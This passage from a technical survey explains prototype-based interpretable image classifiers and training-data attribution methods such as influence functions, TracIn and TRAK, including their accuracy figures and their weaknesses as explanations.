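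Finally, training readjusts the weights of the linear layer while the image network and the prototypes stay fixed. It pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the classifier relies less on reasoning such as "it must be this species because it doesn't look like that one". The order of the stages matters because fine-tuning the image network after projection changes the embedding of the patch in the photograph, and the stored prototype then no longer matches the picture on the screen.

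Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard image networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. The differences from the original networks ranged from 2.9 percentage points better to 3.5 points worse. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes used for each answer.

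### What later designs cite

Many later systems keep the basic design, but some omit the projection. Without it, a prototype need not match any part of a training example exactly, so the picture shown for it may be only an approximation.

ProtoViT replaces the older kind of image network with a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small squares and repeatedly mixes information between them. As Baniecki and Biecek describe it, each prototype has up to four small pieces instead of one patch. The program matches the pieces one by one, measures each match by cosine similarity, and adds the results, so a perfect match of four pieces scores 4. ProtoViT projects its prototypes onto pieces of real training photographs, so it can cite those pieces.

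PIP-Net treats each number in a patch embedding as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors. A softmax across the numbers at each position ideally leaves one close to 1 and the others close to 0. The last layer's weights cannot be negative, so a match can only add to a class's score. Before training on labels, the network learns to assign the same prototypes to two altered versions of a picture, which should bring its measure of similarity closer to a person's. To show what a prototype means, a program finds pictures in which its number is high, but these pictures are not used in the calculation.

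*ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) builds a prototype network that decides whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda. The network turns the sentence into one embedding, measures its distance to each of 20 prototypes, and passes the distances to a linear layer. Training pulls each prototype towards the embedding of at least one training sentence, but never replaces the prototype with that embedding. The user sees the training sentences nearest to the prototypes that most influenced the answer.

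Das and colleagues call these explanations faithful by design because the linear layer works directly on the distances to the prototypes. That is true of the prototypes, but users see only the sentences closest to them. If the closest sentence is still far from the prototype, it may have features that the prototype lacks.

Some text classes, unlike bird species, are defined by what is missing. A sentence counts as propaganda because it contains something like a loaded word, and as "not propaganda" because it contains nothing of the kind, so no example can show what puts a sentence in the second class. ProtoTEx uses a single prototype for the whole "not propaganda" class and trains it separately from the other 19. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.75, the same as that of BART-large, the language model it was built on. A simpler version without the "not propaganda" prototype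 scored 0.62, and a nearest-neighbour vote using BART-large scored 0.67. The prototype clearly helps the classifier, but it explains little to the reader, since an ordinary sentence is weak evidence that another sentence is ordinary. The same problem may arise when a classifier labels a mole "benign".

| System | What a prototype is | Do the training examples shown enter the calculation? |
|---|---|---|
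| ProtoPNet | The embedding of one patch | Yes, after projection |
| ProtoViT | The embeddings of up to four small pieces | Yes, after projection |
| PIP-Net | One number in the patch embedding | No, a program looks them up afterwards |
| ProtoTEx | A free vector for a whole sentence | No, they are the vector's nearest neighbours |

### Moving a match from head to stomach

Projection establishes that the classifier used a particular patch, but not that the new bird's head looks like that patch. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this second claim. They argue that the explanation works only if patches that score as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa.

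The main experiment starts with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matches the bird's head. An optimisation program then searches for a tiny change to the pixels that lowers the prototype's score at the head and raises it at the stomach. Each colour value can change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is barely visible. Afterwards, ProtoPNet still names the right species, but the box for the head prototype is on the stomach, sometimes with a higher score than the head had before.

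This was not a matter of a few lucky pictures. Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move the five strongest matches in each to some other place. They succeeded with at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs for one version of ProtoPNet and 93.0% for another. (They also found that ordinary JPEG compression, with no attacker involved, can change the scores a great deal.)

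The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to mislead it. This reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also cut accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, which few users would accept. But the training pictures were altered to cause wrong labels, while the stomach experiment leaves the label unchanged. Training on pictures altered to change the matches might reduce accuracy less.

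An attack like this needs access to the network and a program that searches for the right change, so it doesn't show that boxes land on stomachs in ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues also say that the explanations are usually understandable. But the experiment does show that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee visible likeness, because the same prototype can have very different matches in two photographs that look the same to a person. Anyone can see when a box is in the wrong place on a bird, but a user who hopes to learn from the classifier which features matter in a scan or a photograph of a mole may not notice the error.

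### Classifying birds with car parts

Baniecki and Biecek took a ProtoViT trained to classify 200 bird species and replaced its prototypes with car parts. For each prototype, a program searched a collection of car photographs for the pieces with the closest embeddings and substituted them. The replacements are not perfect copies, so the scores shift a little, but fine-tuning the last layer can correct much of the shift.

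They repeated the swap with photographs of 13 bird species that the classifier had never had to recognise. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three versions of ProtoViT, each built on a different vision transformer.

| Vision transformer | Original prototypes | Parts of other bird species | Car parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
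| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |

In the best case, using car parts lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and did as well as using parts of real birds. The method of choosing the parts matters, because the same CaiT version reached only 74.5% when the researchers used the car photographs in the normal projection stage.

Some of the matches are understandable. The eye of a least auklet, a small seabird, matched a car headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Black wings matched black car doors, and blue and red feathers matched blue and red paintwork. Baniecki and Biecek warn against reading much into such pairs, since people are good at finding a resemblance once a program has paired two pictures. They think the same bias affects how people judge normal prototypes.

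The classifier can still work after a black wing prototype is replaced with a car door, because its last layer receives only a list of numbers. It succeeds whenever those numbers differ reliably between species, and a car door whose embedding is close to the wing's produces almost the same numbers. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes mean what they appear to mean, although developers often present accuracy and prototypes together.

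Baniecki and Biecek altered ProtoViT on purpose, and their program chose the closest pieces it could find in a large collection. Their result therefore does not show that an ordinary ProtoViT recognises birds by their likeness to cars. In an unaltered model, the prototypes are pieces of the right species, and an ornithologist might well accept many of the matches. Even in the altered model, the citations accurately record the calculation. But the swap undermines the inference that a high score means two pieces look alike for reasons a person would recognise, and someone has to examine the matches to justify that inference.

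Learned prototypes are harder to examine if the model's supplier is dishonest. Baniecki and Biecek show that someone who controls the training can plant a hidden trigger that changes a prototype network's answer without leaving any sign in the explanation.

### When several prototypes repeat one feature

Ten matches to a species' prototypes are no more evidence than one if all ten prototypes come from the same patch of red on the head. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, say that prototypes usually concentrate on repeated concepts. They group the patch embeddings of a large general-purpose vision model into clusters to get a set of distinct parts for each class, instead of learning the prototypes by trial and error.

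Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, trace the repetition to the normal training penalty for wrong labels. Late in training, this penalty draws all the embeddings of a class towards their average, which is called neural collapse. If the embeddings all reached the average, every prototype of the class would have the same best position. Earlier systems added a penalty for similar prototypes, but the penalty for wrong labels can outweigh it. Real networks only approach full collapse, so the mathematics does not prove Jia and colleagues' claim that the repetition is inevitable.

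Their system, AMP, makes exact duplicates impossible. It requires the prototypes of each class to have length 1 and to be at right angles to one another, and it restores this condition after every training step. The score for a class is

score = Σ *σₖ* × max (*uₖ* · *f*)²

where *uₖ* is the *k*th prototype, *σₖ* is its weight, and the maximum runs over all the patch embeddings *f* in the picture. The term *uₖ* · *f* measures how far *f* extends in the direction of *uₖ*. With two identical prototypes, one patch could earn the same points twice. With prototypes at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem limits what a patch can earn. Before weighting, its squared terms can't add up to more than its own squared length, so points from one prototype leave fewer for the others.

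Training also pushes the weights of unneeded prototypes to exactly zero. Each class starts with ten prototypes, and most bird pictures end up using three. Two further penalties favour matches that are concentrated in one place and don't overlap. AMP needs these penalties because vectors at right angles can still respond to the same part of a picture.

With one of the networks that Jia and colleagues tested, AMP classified 88.4% of bird pictures correctly, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier prototype system and 84.0% for ProtoPNet. AMP scored 76.8 out of 100 for consistency, which is how reliably a prototype matches the same body part in different pictures, and ProtoPNet scored 56.0. In these tests, AMP's accuracy fell to 85.2% and its consistency to 65.0 without the right-angle rule, which removes duplicate prototypes. Removing any other component lowered both scores less.

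AMP doesn't project its prototypes, so the training patches it cites come from a search afterwards, as in PIP-Net. Its score also squares each term, so a patch pointing in exactly the opposite direction from a prototype matches as well as one pointing the same way. In principle, the search could therefore return a training patch that points in the opposite direction from the patch in the new picture.

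### Where the match comes from

The box on the screen marks the position of the best-matching patch embedding. Pixels outside the box may also have affected the match, although people often assume that only the pixels inside it did. An image network computes each patch embedding through many layers, and every layer brings in information from neighbouring positions. By the last layer, the embedding at the bird's head may also depend on its tail and on the branch behind it.

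Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this effect, which they call spatial misalignment, in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They took the strongest match in each test photograph of a bird and drew the usual box around it. Then they used an optimisation program to try to weaken the match by changing only pixels outside the box. If the match depended only on the pixels inside the box, these changes would not affect it.

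In ProtoPNet, the score of the strongest match fell by 23.7% on average. The box often shifted, and accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. Results for other designs varied widely. The match score fell by only 3.4% in TesNet, which measures how far a patch extends in the direction of a prototype instead of the distance between them. In ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the score fell by 6.5% but accuracy fell by 12.1 points, so accuracy can drop sharply even when the match score changes little.

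Their remedy changes training in two ways. Each picture goes through the network twice, once complete and once with everything hidden except the region around a match, and a penalty applies if the similarity scores differ. The training pictures also have random rectangles greyed out or filled with noise. Together, these changes shrank the drop in ProtoPNet's score from 23.7% to 1.7%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 76.5%. The double pass lengthens training by about 40%. Hiding random rectangles adds almost no time and reduced the drop to 5.0% on its own.

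This is a much better trade-off than adversarial training offered against the stomach attack, but the two results concern different attacks. Sacha and colleagues protect a match against changes outside the box, while the stomach experiment also altered the pixels where the match was.

Vision transformers make the spatial problem worse because each small square of the image can draw on every other square from the first layer onwards. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested several prototype systems built on vision transformers by processing each region of the image with all the others removed. If the regions in the explanation contained the evidence, accuracy should have stayed high. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction, since a network might fail only because it had not been trained on isolated regions. The table shows percentage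 accuracy on the 200 bird species.

| System | Normal | Each region alone | Each region alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |

ProtoViT's accuracy dropped almost to the level of random guessing, partly because its regions were small. Larger regions brought it back up to 44.8%. SOP, which already processes its groups of features separately, lost only 5 points, so the test doesn't cause a large drop in every classifier. Zhu and colleagues' system recovered most of its accuracy with retraining, which suggests that its parts contain enough information to identify the bird, but that the normal version gets much of its information from elsewhere.

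Tomczyk and colleagues also painted over a part with the average colour and measured how much of that part's score remained. The figure was 83.7% in ProtoPNet and 85.6% in the system of Zhu and colleagues, which has clearly distinct parts, so removing duplicates did not reduce this problem. If a program still awarded most of the points for a mole's ragged border after a dermatologist had covered the border, the dermatologist would have little reason to trust that those points measured it.

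The score that remains after a part is removed may not all come from the rest of the picture. In ProtoViT, a part's score kept 82.5% of its value when the part was removed, but it also changed by only 9.8% when everything else was removed. Either the part or the rest of the picture may be enough alone, or most of the score may be a baseline that almost any patch would get. Both possibilities are bad for the explanation, but only the first involves information leaking in from elsewhere.

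### Scoring each part alone

Tomczyk and colleagues propose a classifier, IsoPartFormer, in which this kind of leakage cannot occur. It first separates the bird from the background and divides it into six parts, without using part labels. The vision transformer then processes each part separately. The program compares the result with each species' prototype for that part, and the similarity becomes one term in that species' score.

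Some evidence lies in combinations of parts, such as a dark head with a pale breast, so the program also processes each of the 15 possible pairs of parts and gives each pair its own term. The final score is exactly the sum of the six part terms and the 15 pair terms. Evidence that neither part shows alone appears in the explanation under the pair's term.

Isolating the parts reduced accuracy only slightly. IsoPartFormer classified 91.9% of the bird pictures correctly, compared with 92.6% for the same model with normal mixing between parts. A smaller version, comparable in size to the system of Zhu and colleagues, got 90.7%, while that system, which has leakage, got 89.2%. Across eleven collections of pictures, the large version averaged 94.3% and the best competitor 93.7%, but the large version fell behind on some collections of general objects. Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that this is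 partly because the model doesn't use the background, which may help to identify a ship or an aeroplane.

The explanations improved far more than the accuracy. When the researchers painted over a part, only 5.9% of its score remained. They also ranked the parts in two ways, by the points assigned to each part and by how much removing it changed the prediction. On a scale where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, IsoPartFormer scored 0.94, ProtoPNet 0.17 and ProtoViT 0.11. No competitor scored above 0.34.

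Consistency scores from different papers are hard to compare. ProtoPNet scored 56.0 in tests by Jia and colleagues but 2.5 in tests by Tomczyk and colleagues, who ran it on a different image network. A builder choosing between AMP and IsoPartFormer would have to test both on the same network and pictures.

Unlike ProtoPNet, IsoPartFormer never projects its learned prototype vectors onto training pictures. The screen shows each part beside the same part in training photographs of the predicted species, but those photographs only illustrate the answer. A user can see exactly which pixels of the new picture contributed to the score, but learns less about which training examples they matched.

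Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, try to ensure that the comparison depends only on what the image part and the prototype show. Their system cuts a picture into parts, masks everything outside the part it is examining, and finds the prototypes most similar to that part. The prototypes determine which concepts are present, such as "grey hair", and the concepts determine the label. Halfway through training, the system replaces every prototype with the closest image part from the training set. It also computes each prototype's embedding from the prototype's picture, so the embedding can't contain anything that the picture doesn't.

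Colamonaco and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of other classifiers that decide through named concepts. The design needs more preparation than ProtoPNet because someone has to supply concept labels and a model that cuts out the parts, although a vision-language model can produce the labels. A hospital might find the extra work worthwhile for a few well-understood features of moles. Both this system and IsoPartFormer still use the whole picture to locate the parts, so the surroundings can affect which pixels belong to a part, even though they can't add to its score once the program has cut it out.

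## Finding supporting examples after the prediction is made

A hospital that already relies on an ordinary network may prefer to keep it unchanged and calculate, after each prediction, which training photographs affected it. Most of these post-hoc methods estimate each photograph's influence, which is how much the prediction would have changed if the network had been trained without that photograph.

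### The cost of deleting and retraining

The direct way to measure a training image's influence on a prediction is to delete the image, retrain the network and compare the two predictions. Doing this for all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, would take 104 days even at three minutes per run.

Randomness in training makes supporting examples harder to find. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For a typical test picture, training randomness produced 3.43 times as much variance in the output as the choice of subset did. The effect of a single training photograph is smaller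 still, and would be undetectable without averaging over many runs.

Averaging over training runs gives the effect of training examples on a typical new network trained the same way. Ilyas and Engstrom, in *MAGIC* (2025), instead fix the starting weights and the order of the examples, so only the data can change the result. This gives the effect on one particular network, which is what a dermatologist who doubts that network's verdict wants to know.

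Even a perfect measurement of influence can mislead when training examples can replace each other. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes four groups of training data and a model that succeeds if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any single group changes nothing, so each group's measured influence is zero, even though removing both groups in either pair would make the model fail. Two near-identical photographs of one mole would cause the same problem. The Shapley value, which averages an example's effect over all possible training subsets, would divide the credit between them, but as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues note in *Bergson* (2026), computing it exactly for *n* examples takes 2ⁿ retrainings.

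### Influence functions

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) work out what happens when an example counts very slightly more or less in training. They then extrapolate to estimate the effect of removing the example, without actually deleting it.

Training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise the average penalty *L* over *n* examples. At the minimum, the slope of the average penalty is zero. If example *z* now gets a little extra weight *ε*, the slope becomes *ε*∇*L*(*z*), where ∇*L*(*z*), the gradient, is the list of slopes of *z*'s penalty with respect to each weight of the network. The weights have to move until the total slope is zero again, and how far they move depends on how sharply the average penalty curves. The Hessian *H*, a table of second derivatives, measures that curvature, and the weights shift by about −*ε* *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).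 Deleting the example corresponds to *ε* = −1/*n*, so

change in weights ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Multiplying by the gradient for the new input gives the effect on its penalty:

change in penalty ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(new)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

A positive result means that the penalty would rise without *z*, so *z* was helping.

The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum and that the average penalty is smooth and bowl-shaped. Neural networks violate both assumptions, because their penalty surfaces have many dips and training usually stops before reaching the bottom of one. Koh and Liang add a damping term that makes the surface behave like a bowl near the trained weights, and in a tiny network with 2,616 weights the estimates still tracked the results of retraining fairly well.

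The Hessian is also enormous, with 100 trillion entries for a network of ten million weights. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating *H*⁻¹∇*L*(new) in repeated steps. Each step takes about as much computation as a few gradients, and afterward they need only one dot product per training example.

### One parameter, by formula and by retraining

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how far the formula can be from retraining. Let *x* be how irregular a mole's border is compared with the average. The classifier computes the score *θx* and outputs "malignant" if the score is positive. Its training set has nine moles:

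- four malignant moles with *x* = 1
- four benign moles with *x* = −1
- one very irregular malignant mole with *x* = 2, which somebody labelled benign by mistake

The target score is +1 for "malignant" and −1 for "benign", and the penalty is ½(*θx* − target)². The best *θ* is the sum of *x* × target divided by the sum of *x*², which is (8 − 2) ÷ (8 + 4) = 0.5. A new mole with *x* = 1 therefore scores 0.5.

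For the mislabelled mole, the gradient is (*θx* − target) × *x* = (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. The Hessian is 12/9. The formula gives (1/9) × (9/12) × 4 = 0.333 as the change in *θ* from deleting this mole. Retraining on the other eight moles gives *θ* = 8 ÷ 8 = 1, a change of 0.5.

| Mole removed | Change in the new mole's score, by formula | By retraining |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary malignant mole | −0.042 | −0.045 |
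| An ordinary benign mole | −0.042 | −0.045 |
| The mislabelled mole | +0.333 | +0.500 |

The formula's estimate is about 8% too low for the ordinary moles and a third too low for the mislabelled one. It divides by the curvature of the full training set, 12, but the exact result from retraining depends on the curvature that remains, which is 8 without the mislabelled mole. Unusual examples contribute a lot of the curvature, so in this model the formula underestimates their effect the most. With a neural network, the formula has other errors too, because the penalty isn't a simple bowl.

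Benign moles in the training data support a "malignant" prediction as much as malignant ones do. The classifier learns from smooth benign moles that a ragged border indicates cancer, so removing one from the training data weakens that association.

### Splitting up the last layer's score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divide a network's score for a label among the training examples. They need a last layer trained with an extra penalty, *λ* times the squared size of its weights. When training has settled, the pull of this penalty exactly balances the pull of the training examples, which forces the last layer's weights to be a weighted sum of the training embeddings. The score of a new input is then

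score = Σ *αᵢ* (*fᵢ* · *f*)

*αᵢ* = −(1 / 2*λn*) × (slope of example *i*'s penalty with respect to its score)

Here *fᵢ* and *f* are the embeddings of training example *i* and the new input. An example with a large positive term, called a representer point, raises the score. To have such a term, an example must have both an embedding similar to the new input's and a large *αᵢ*.

On CIFAR-10, the method took 7 seconds to prepare the last layer and then 0.1 seconds per test picture. Influence functions took 267 seconds per picture.

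The sum is exact, but it doesn't show what would happen if an example were missing, because retraining without that example would change the other terms too. The sum also treats the embeddings as fixed, although the same training photographs helped shape them. If the hospital's network was trained without the extra penalty, Yeh and colleagues' method fits a new last layer to imitate the old one. The new layer matched the old one almost perfectly in their test, but the explanation is then of the new layer's predictions.

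### Following the training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, which measures how much each training example lowered the penalty on the new input during the actual training run. Suppose the network learns from one example at a time. Each time it learns from a training example *z*, the penalty on the new input rises or falls a little, and *z*'s score is the total of the falls minus the total of the rises. The scores of all the training examples add up to the total drop in the penalty over training.

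Recording these changes would require knowing the new input before training began. TracIn therefore estimates them. A step of size *η* on example *z* moves the weights by −*η*∇*L*(*z*), which lowers the penalty on the new input by about *η* ∇*L*(new) · ∇*L*(*z*). The practical version adds up this product over a few checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training:

score = Σ *ηₖ* ∇*L*(new) · ∇*L*(*z*), with both gradients taken at checkpoint *k*

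TracIn needs no Hessian and doesn't require training to reach a minimum. Its formula assumes small steps of plain gradient descent, taken on one example at a time. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the one-example assumption unrealistic because real training uses minibatches. Garima and colleagues handle a minibatch by giving each example its own gradient product divided by the batch size.

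TracIn's results depend on which checkpoints it uses. When Garima and colleagues used it to look for wrong labels in CIFAR-10, they found more deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more trucks with the 150th, probably because the network learned these categories at different times. The last checkpoint alone is a poor choice because the gradients are small by then.

Garima and colleagues prefer their measure, TracIn, to deletion because of how each handles near copies. TracIn credits both copies of a photograph, while deleting either one would change almost nothing. However, TracIn can also credit a photograph for something the model would have learned from the rest of the archive anyway. Its scores are a better measure of how much training used an example than of how much the model depends on it.

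### Learning the effects from many networks

Influence can also be treated as a problem in statistics. *DsDm* (2024) describes the two steps. First, train many networks, each on a random subset of the data, and record each one's output for the new input. Then fit a linear regression:

output ≈ *b* + Σ *wᵢ* × (1 if example *i* was in the subset, 0 if not)

In the fitted formula, called a datamodel, the coefficient *wᵢ* estimates the average effect of including example *i*. A datamodel doesn't require a bowl-shaped penalty or access to any network's weights, but it assumes that the effects of separate examples roughly add up. *Datamodels* (2022) tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 with subsets containing half the data, and the predictions almost perfectly matched the average outputs of networks trained on new subsets. Near copies get some credit because many subsets contain only one of the two.

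The drawback is that this method requires training many networks. A regression on CIFAR-10 has 50,000 coefficients to estimate, and each trained network provides only one data point per new input.

TRAK gets a similar linear prediction from far fewer networks. It treats a trained network as if its output were a linear function of its weights, so that an example's gradient takes the place of its features. These gradients have millions of numbers, so TRAK shortens them with a random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between them. The score of training example *i* is

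score = (1 − *pᵢ*) × *g*ᵀ (*G*ᵀ*G*)⁻¹ *gᵢ*

where *g* and *gᵢ* are the shortened gradients of the new input and the training example, *G* stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and *pᵢ* is the probability the network gives to example *i*'s label. TRAK then averages over several networks, since a single one gives noisy scores.

### Why a large influence can be poor support

TRAK's factor (1 − *pᵢ*) measures how wrong the network still is about the training example. The same factor appears inside *αᵢ* and inside every gradient of the penalty. Koh and Liang write it out for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. With labels *y* of +1 or −1, their estimate of the rise in penalty after a deletion is proportional to

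*y*(new) *y* × (1 − *p*(new)) × (1 − *p*) × *x*(new)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *x*

Only the last part measures similarity. Suppose the network gives a textbook melanoma a 99.9% probability of being malignant, and gives a mislabelled melanoma only a 5% probability of its recorded label, "benign". Their factors are 0.001 and 0.95. If both are equally similar to the new mole, the mislabelled one has 950 times as much influence, in the opposite direction. A dermatologist would want to see the textbook case as a precedent, but it has almost no influence because the network has already learned it well.

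The Hessian also raises the estimated influence of unusual examples. Its inverse is large in directions where few other training examples vary, because little else constrains the weights there. An example that is both odd and mislabelled can rank near the top for many inputs. In the nine-mole model, such an example ranks first for every possible new mole, with eight times the estimated influence of any other. Garima and colleagues use this tendency to find wrong labels. They mislabelled 10% of CIFAR-10's training pictures and ranked every picture by its influence on its own penalty. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the first fifth of TracIn's list.

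Yeh and colleagues found a milder case in an animal-recognition network that mistook 12 of 181 antelopes for deer. The same four training photographs were among the strongest evidence against "antelope" for all 12. These photographs showed antelopes alongside other animals and were labelled as one of the others, such as a zebra or an elephant. Finding them is useful to someone repairing the training set, but a photograph labelled "elephant" is very little help to a user judging whether an animal is a deer.

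The factor for the new input, 1 − *p*(new), causes a separate problem. When the network is almost certain of its answer, this factor is close to zero, and so is the influence of every training example. Yeh and colleagues found that influence functions returned exactly zero for every training picture on over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures they tried. Representer points avoid this because they explain the score, which does not flatten out as the penalty does.

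A training example can also help a prediction without looking like the input. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish using embeddings from a large image network. Some of the training pictures that most helped it to recognise a clownfish were of dogs. Such pictures help to mark the boundary between the categories, as the smooth benign moles do. In another of their models, some handwritten sevens in the training data made a different seven harder to recognise. Both results correctly describe how the predictions depend on the training data, but most people would be baffled to see a dog listed as support for "fish".

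Influential examples can explain a model's error and still be bad evidence for its prediction. Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from the data, and three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. For one of these errors, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list. The scores correctly indicated the cause of the mistake, but four children are far too few to predict what will happen to a fifth.

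With language models, incidental words can also make a training document look influential. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt to trace a small model's toxic language to its training documents. Toxic passages raised a document's influence, but so did common function words and isolated odd words in harmless text. Deleting the most influential tenth of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%.

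### Correcting for outliers

RelatIF divides a training example's influence on the verdict for the new input by the square root of its influence on itself, which measures its influence on the model as a whole. Suppose a mislabelled mole has an influence of 6 on the verdict and 100 on itself, while an ordinary mole has influences of 2 and 4. Plain influence ranks the mislabelled mole first. RelatIF scores it 6 ÷ √100 = 0.6 and the ordinary mole 2 ÷ √4 = 1, so the ordinary mole ranks first.

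In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) explain why this works. For a model with a single output, the error factor appears in both the influence and the divisor, so it cancels, leaving the similarity between gradients and a sign that shows whether the example helps or hurts. A mislabelled mole no longer gets extra weight for being wrong, but it gets no less weight than a correctly labelled one, so it can still rank high if it resembles the new mole. The correction also needs examples that push the model's weights in different directions. The nine-mole model has only one weight, so all nine moles would tie.

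AIDE separates influential examples that support a prediction directly from those that support it by contrast, and does the same for examples that oppose it. The dog could then be listed separately, as a contrast that helps to define "fish".

### Scoring by likeness or fit

The simplest alternative to estimating influence is to search for the training examples with the closest embeddings. The search is quick and the results usually look sensible, but it ignores how the network learned from each example. *LoRIF* (2026) compared two tests of whether attribution methods find influential text, and embedding similarity fitted the general pattern of results worst. Comparing only the directions of gradients is a compromise that accounts for what the network would learn from each example and, like RelatIF, removes the advantage of examples with large errors.

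HD-Explain, by Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, scores pairs of examples by how they fit the trained model. For each example it computes a list *s* with two parts: how the log-probability of the example's label responds to each pixel, and the log-probabilities of all the labels. An ordinary similarity function *k* compares the examples *a* and *b* themselves, and the score combines the two:

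score = *k* *s*(*a*)·*s*(*b*) + *s*(*b*)·∇ₐ*k* + *s*(*a*)·∇ᵦ*k* + ∇ₐ·∇ᵦ*k*

The subscripts show which example's values the slope of *k* refers to. A new mole has no known label, so HD-Explain uses the predicted one.

HD-Explain's formula comes from a measure of how poorly a model matches a set of data. The measure averages the score over all pairs of examples, and training should make that average small. But a small average doesn't establish that a high score for one pair means one example supports the other's label, so the evidence for HD-Explain has to come from testing its citations. The method also treats labels as continuous, although they are discrete. Its practical advantage is that it stores less than methods that keep full gradients. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it keeps 3,072 numbers for the pixels and 10 for the labels, while a full gradient has as many numbers as the network has weights.

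Tailor and colleagues credit examples for reducing uncertainty. Their score for a set of examples *S* is the uncertainty about the new input's output without *S*, minus the uncertainty with it. An ordinary network gives one output and no range around it, so they substitute a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance *v* for every prediction. It treats two inputs as related when the network's output responds to its weights in similar ways for both. The score is then

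information loss = ½ ln(*v* without *S* ÷ *v* with *S*)

In the nine-mole model, with the noise and the initial variance of *θ* both set to 1, the variance for the new mole is 1/(1 + 12) = 1/13. Removing the mislabelled mole raises the variance to 1/9 and gives a loss of 0.184. Removing an ordinary mole raises it to 1/12 and gives a loss of 0.040. The mislabelled mole still ranks first, but its score is less than five times that of an ordinary mole, instead of eight times.

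The mislabeled photograph would score 0.184 with the correct label too, because the calculation doesn't use labels. The score also has no sign, so a photograph that is strong evidence against the verdict ranks as high as one that is equally strong evidence for it. Anyone who uses this method to find support has to check the labels separately. The method's advantage is that it gives a more varied list when it chooses several examples together, because once it has picked one photograph, a near copy reduces the remaining uncertainty much less.

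### What each method demands

| Method | What the user needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Final weights, training data | An approximate solution with the Hessian for each new input |
| Representer points | Embeddings, a specially trained last layer | Seconds of preparation, then very little |
| TracIn | Checkpoints and step sizes | A gradient per example at every checkpoint |
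| Datamodels | The ability to retrain | A very large number of training runs |
| TRAK | Several trained networks | A shortened gradient per example for every network |
| HD-Explain | Final weights, training data | One short list per example |
| Bayesian method | Final weights, training data | A shortened gradient per example, then a search |
| MAGIC | Control of the whole training run | Three to five training runs for each new input |

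Storage can determine which method is practical. Full gradients for 50,000 pictures and a network with ten million weights take up about two terabytes at four bytes per number. Shortening each gradient to 1,000 numbers reduces that to 200 megabytes but loses some accuracy. A hospital that buys its classifier as a sealed product, without access to the weights or training data, can't use any of these methods.

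### The most accurate method in late 2026

As of late 2026, MAGIC is the most accurate of these methods. It saves what it needs to reconstruct the training run, then works backwards from the prediction through every training step, calculating how a small change in each example's weight at that step would have altered the prediction. Adding up these effects gives the exact influence function for that network, without approximating the Hessian or assuming that training reached a minimum.

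Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model, by retraining it 400 times on different subsets of the data. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the results was 0.98 for MAGIC and 0.39 for SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and approximates each one. It was 0.26 for EK-FAC, an influence function that uses an easier-to-compute approximation of the Hessian, and 0.18 for TrackStar, which also compresses the gradients.

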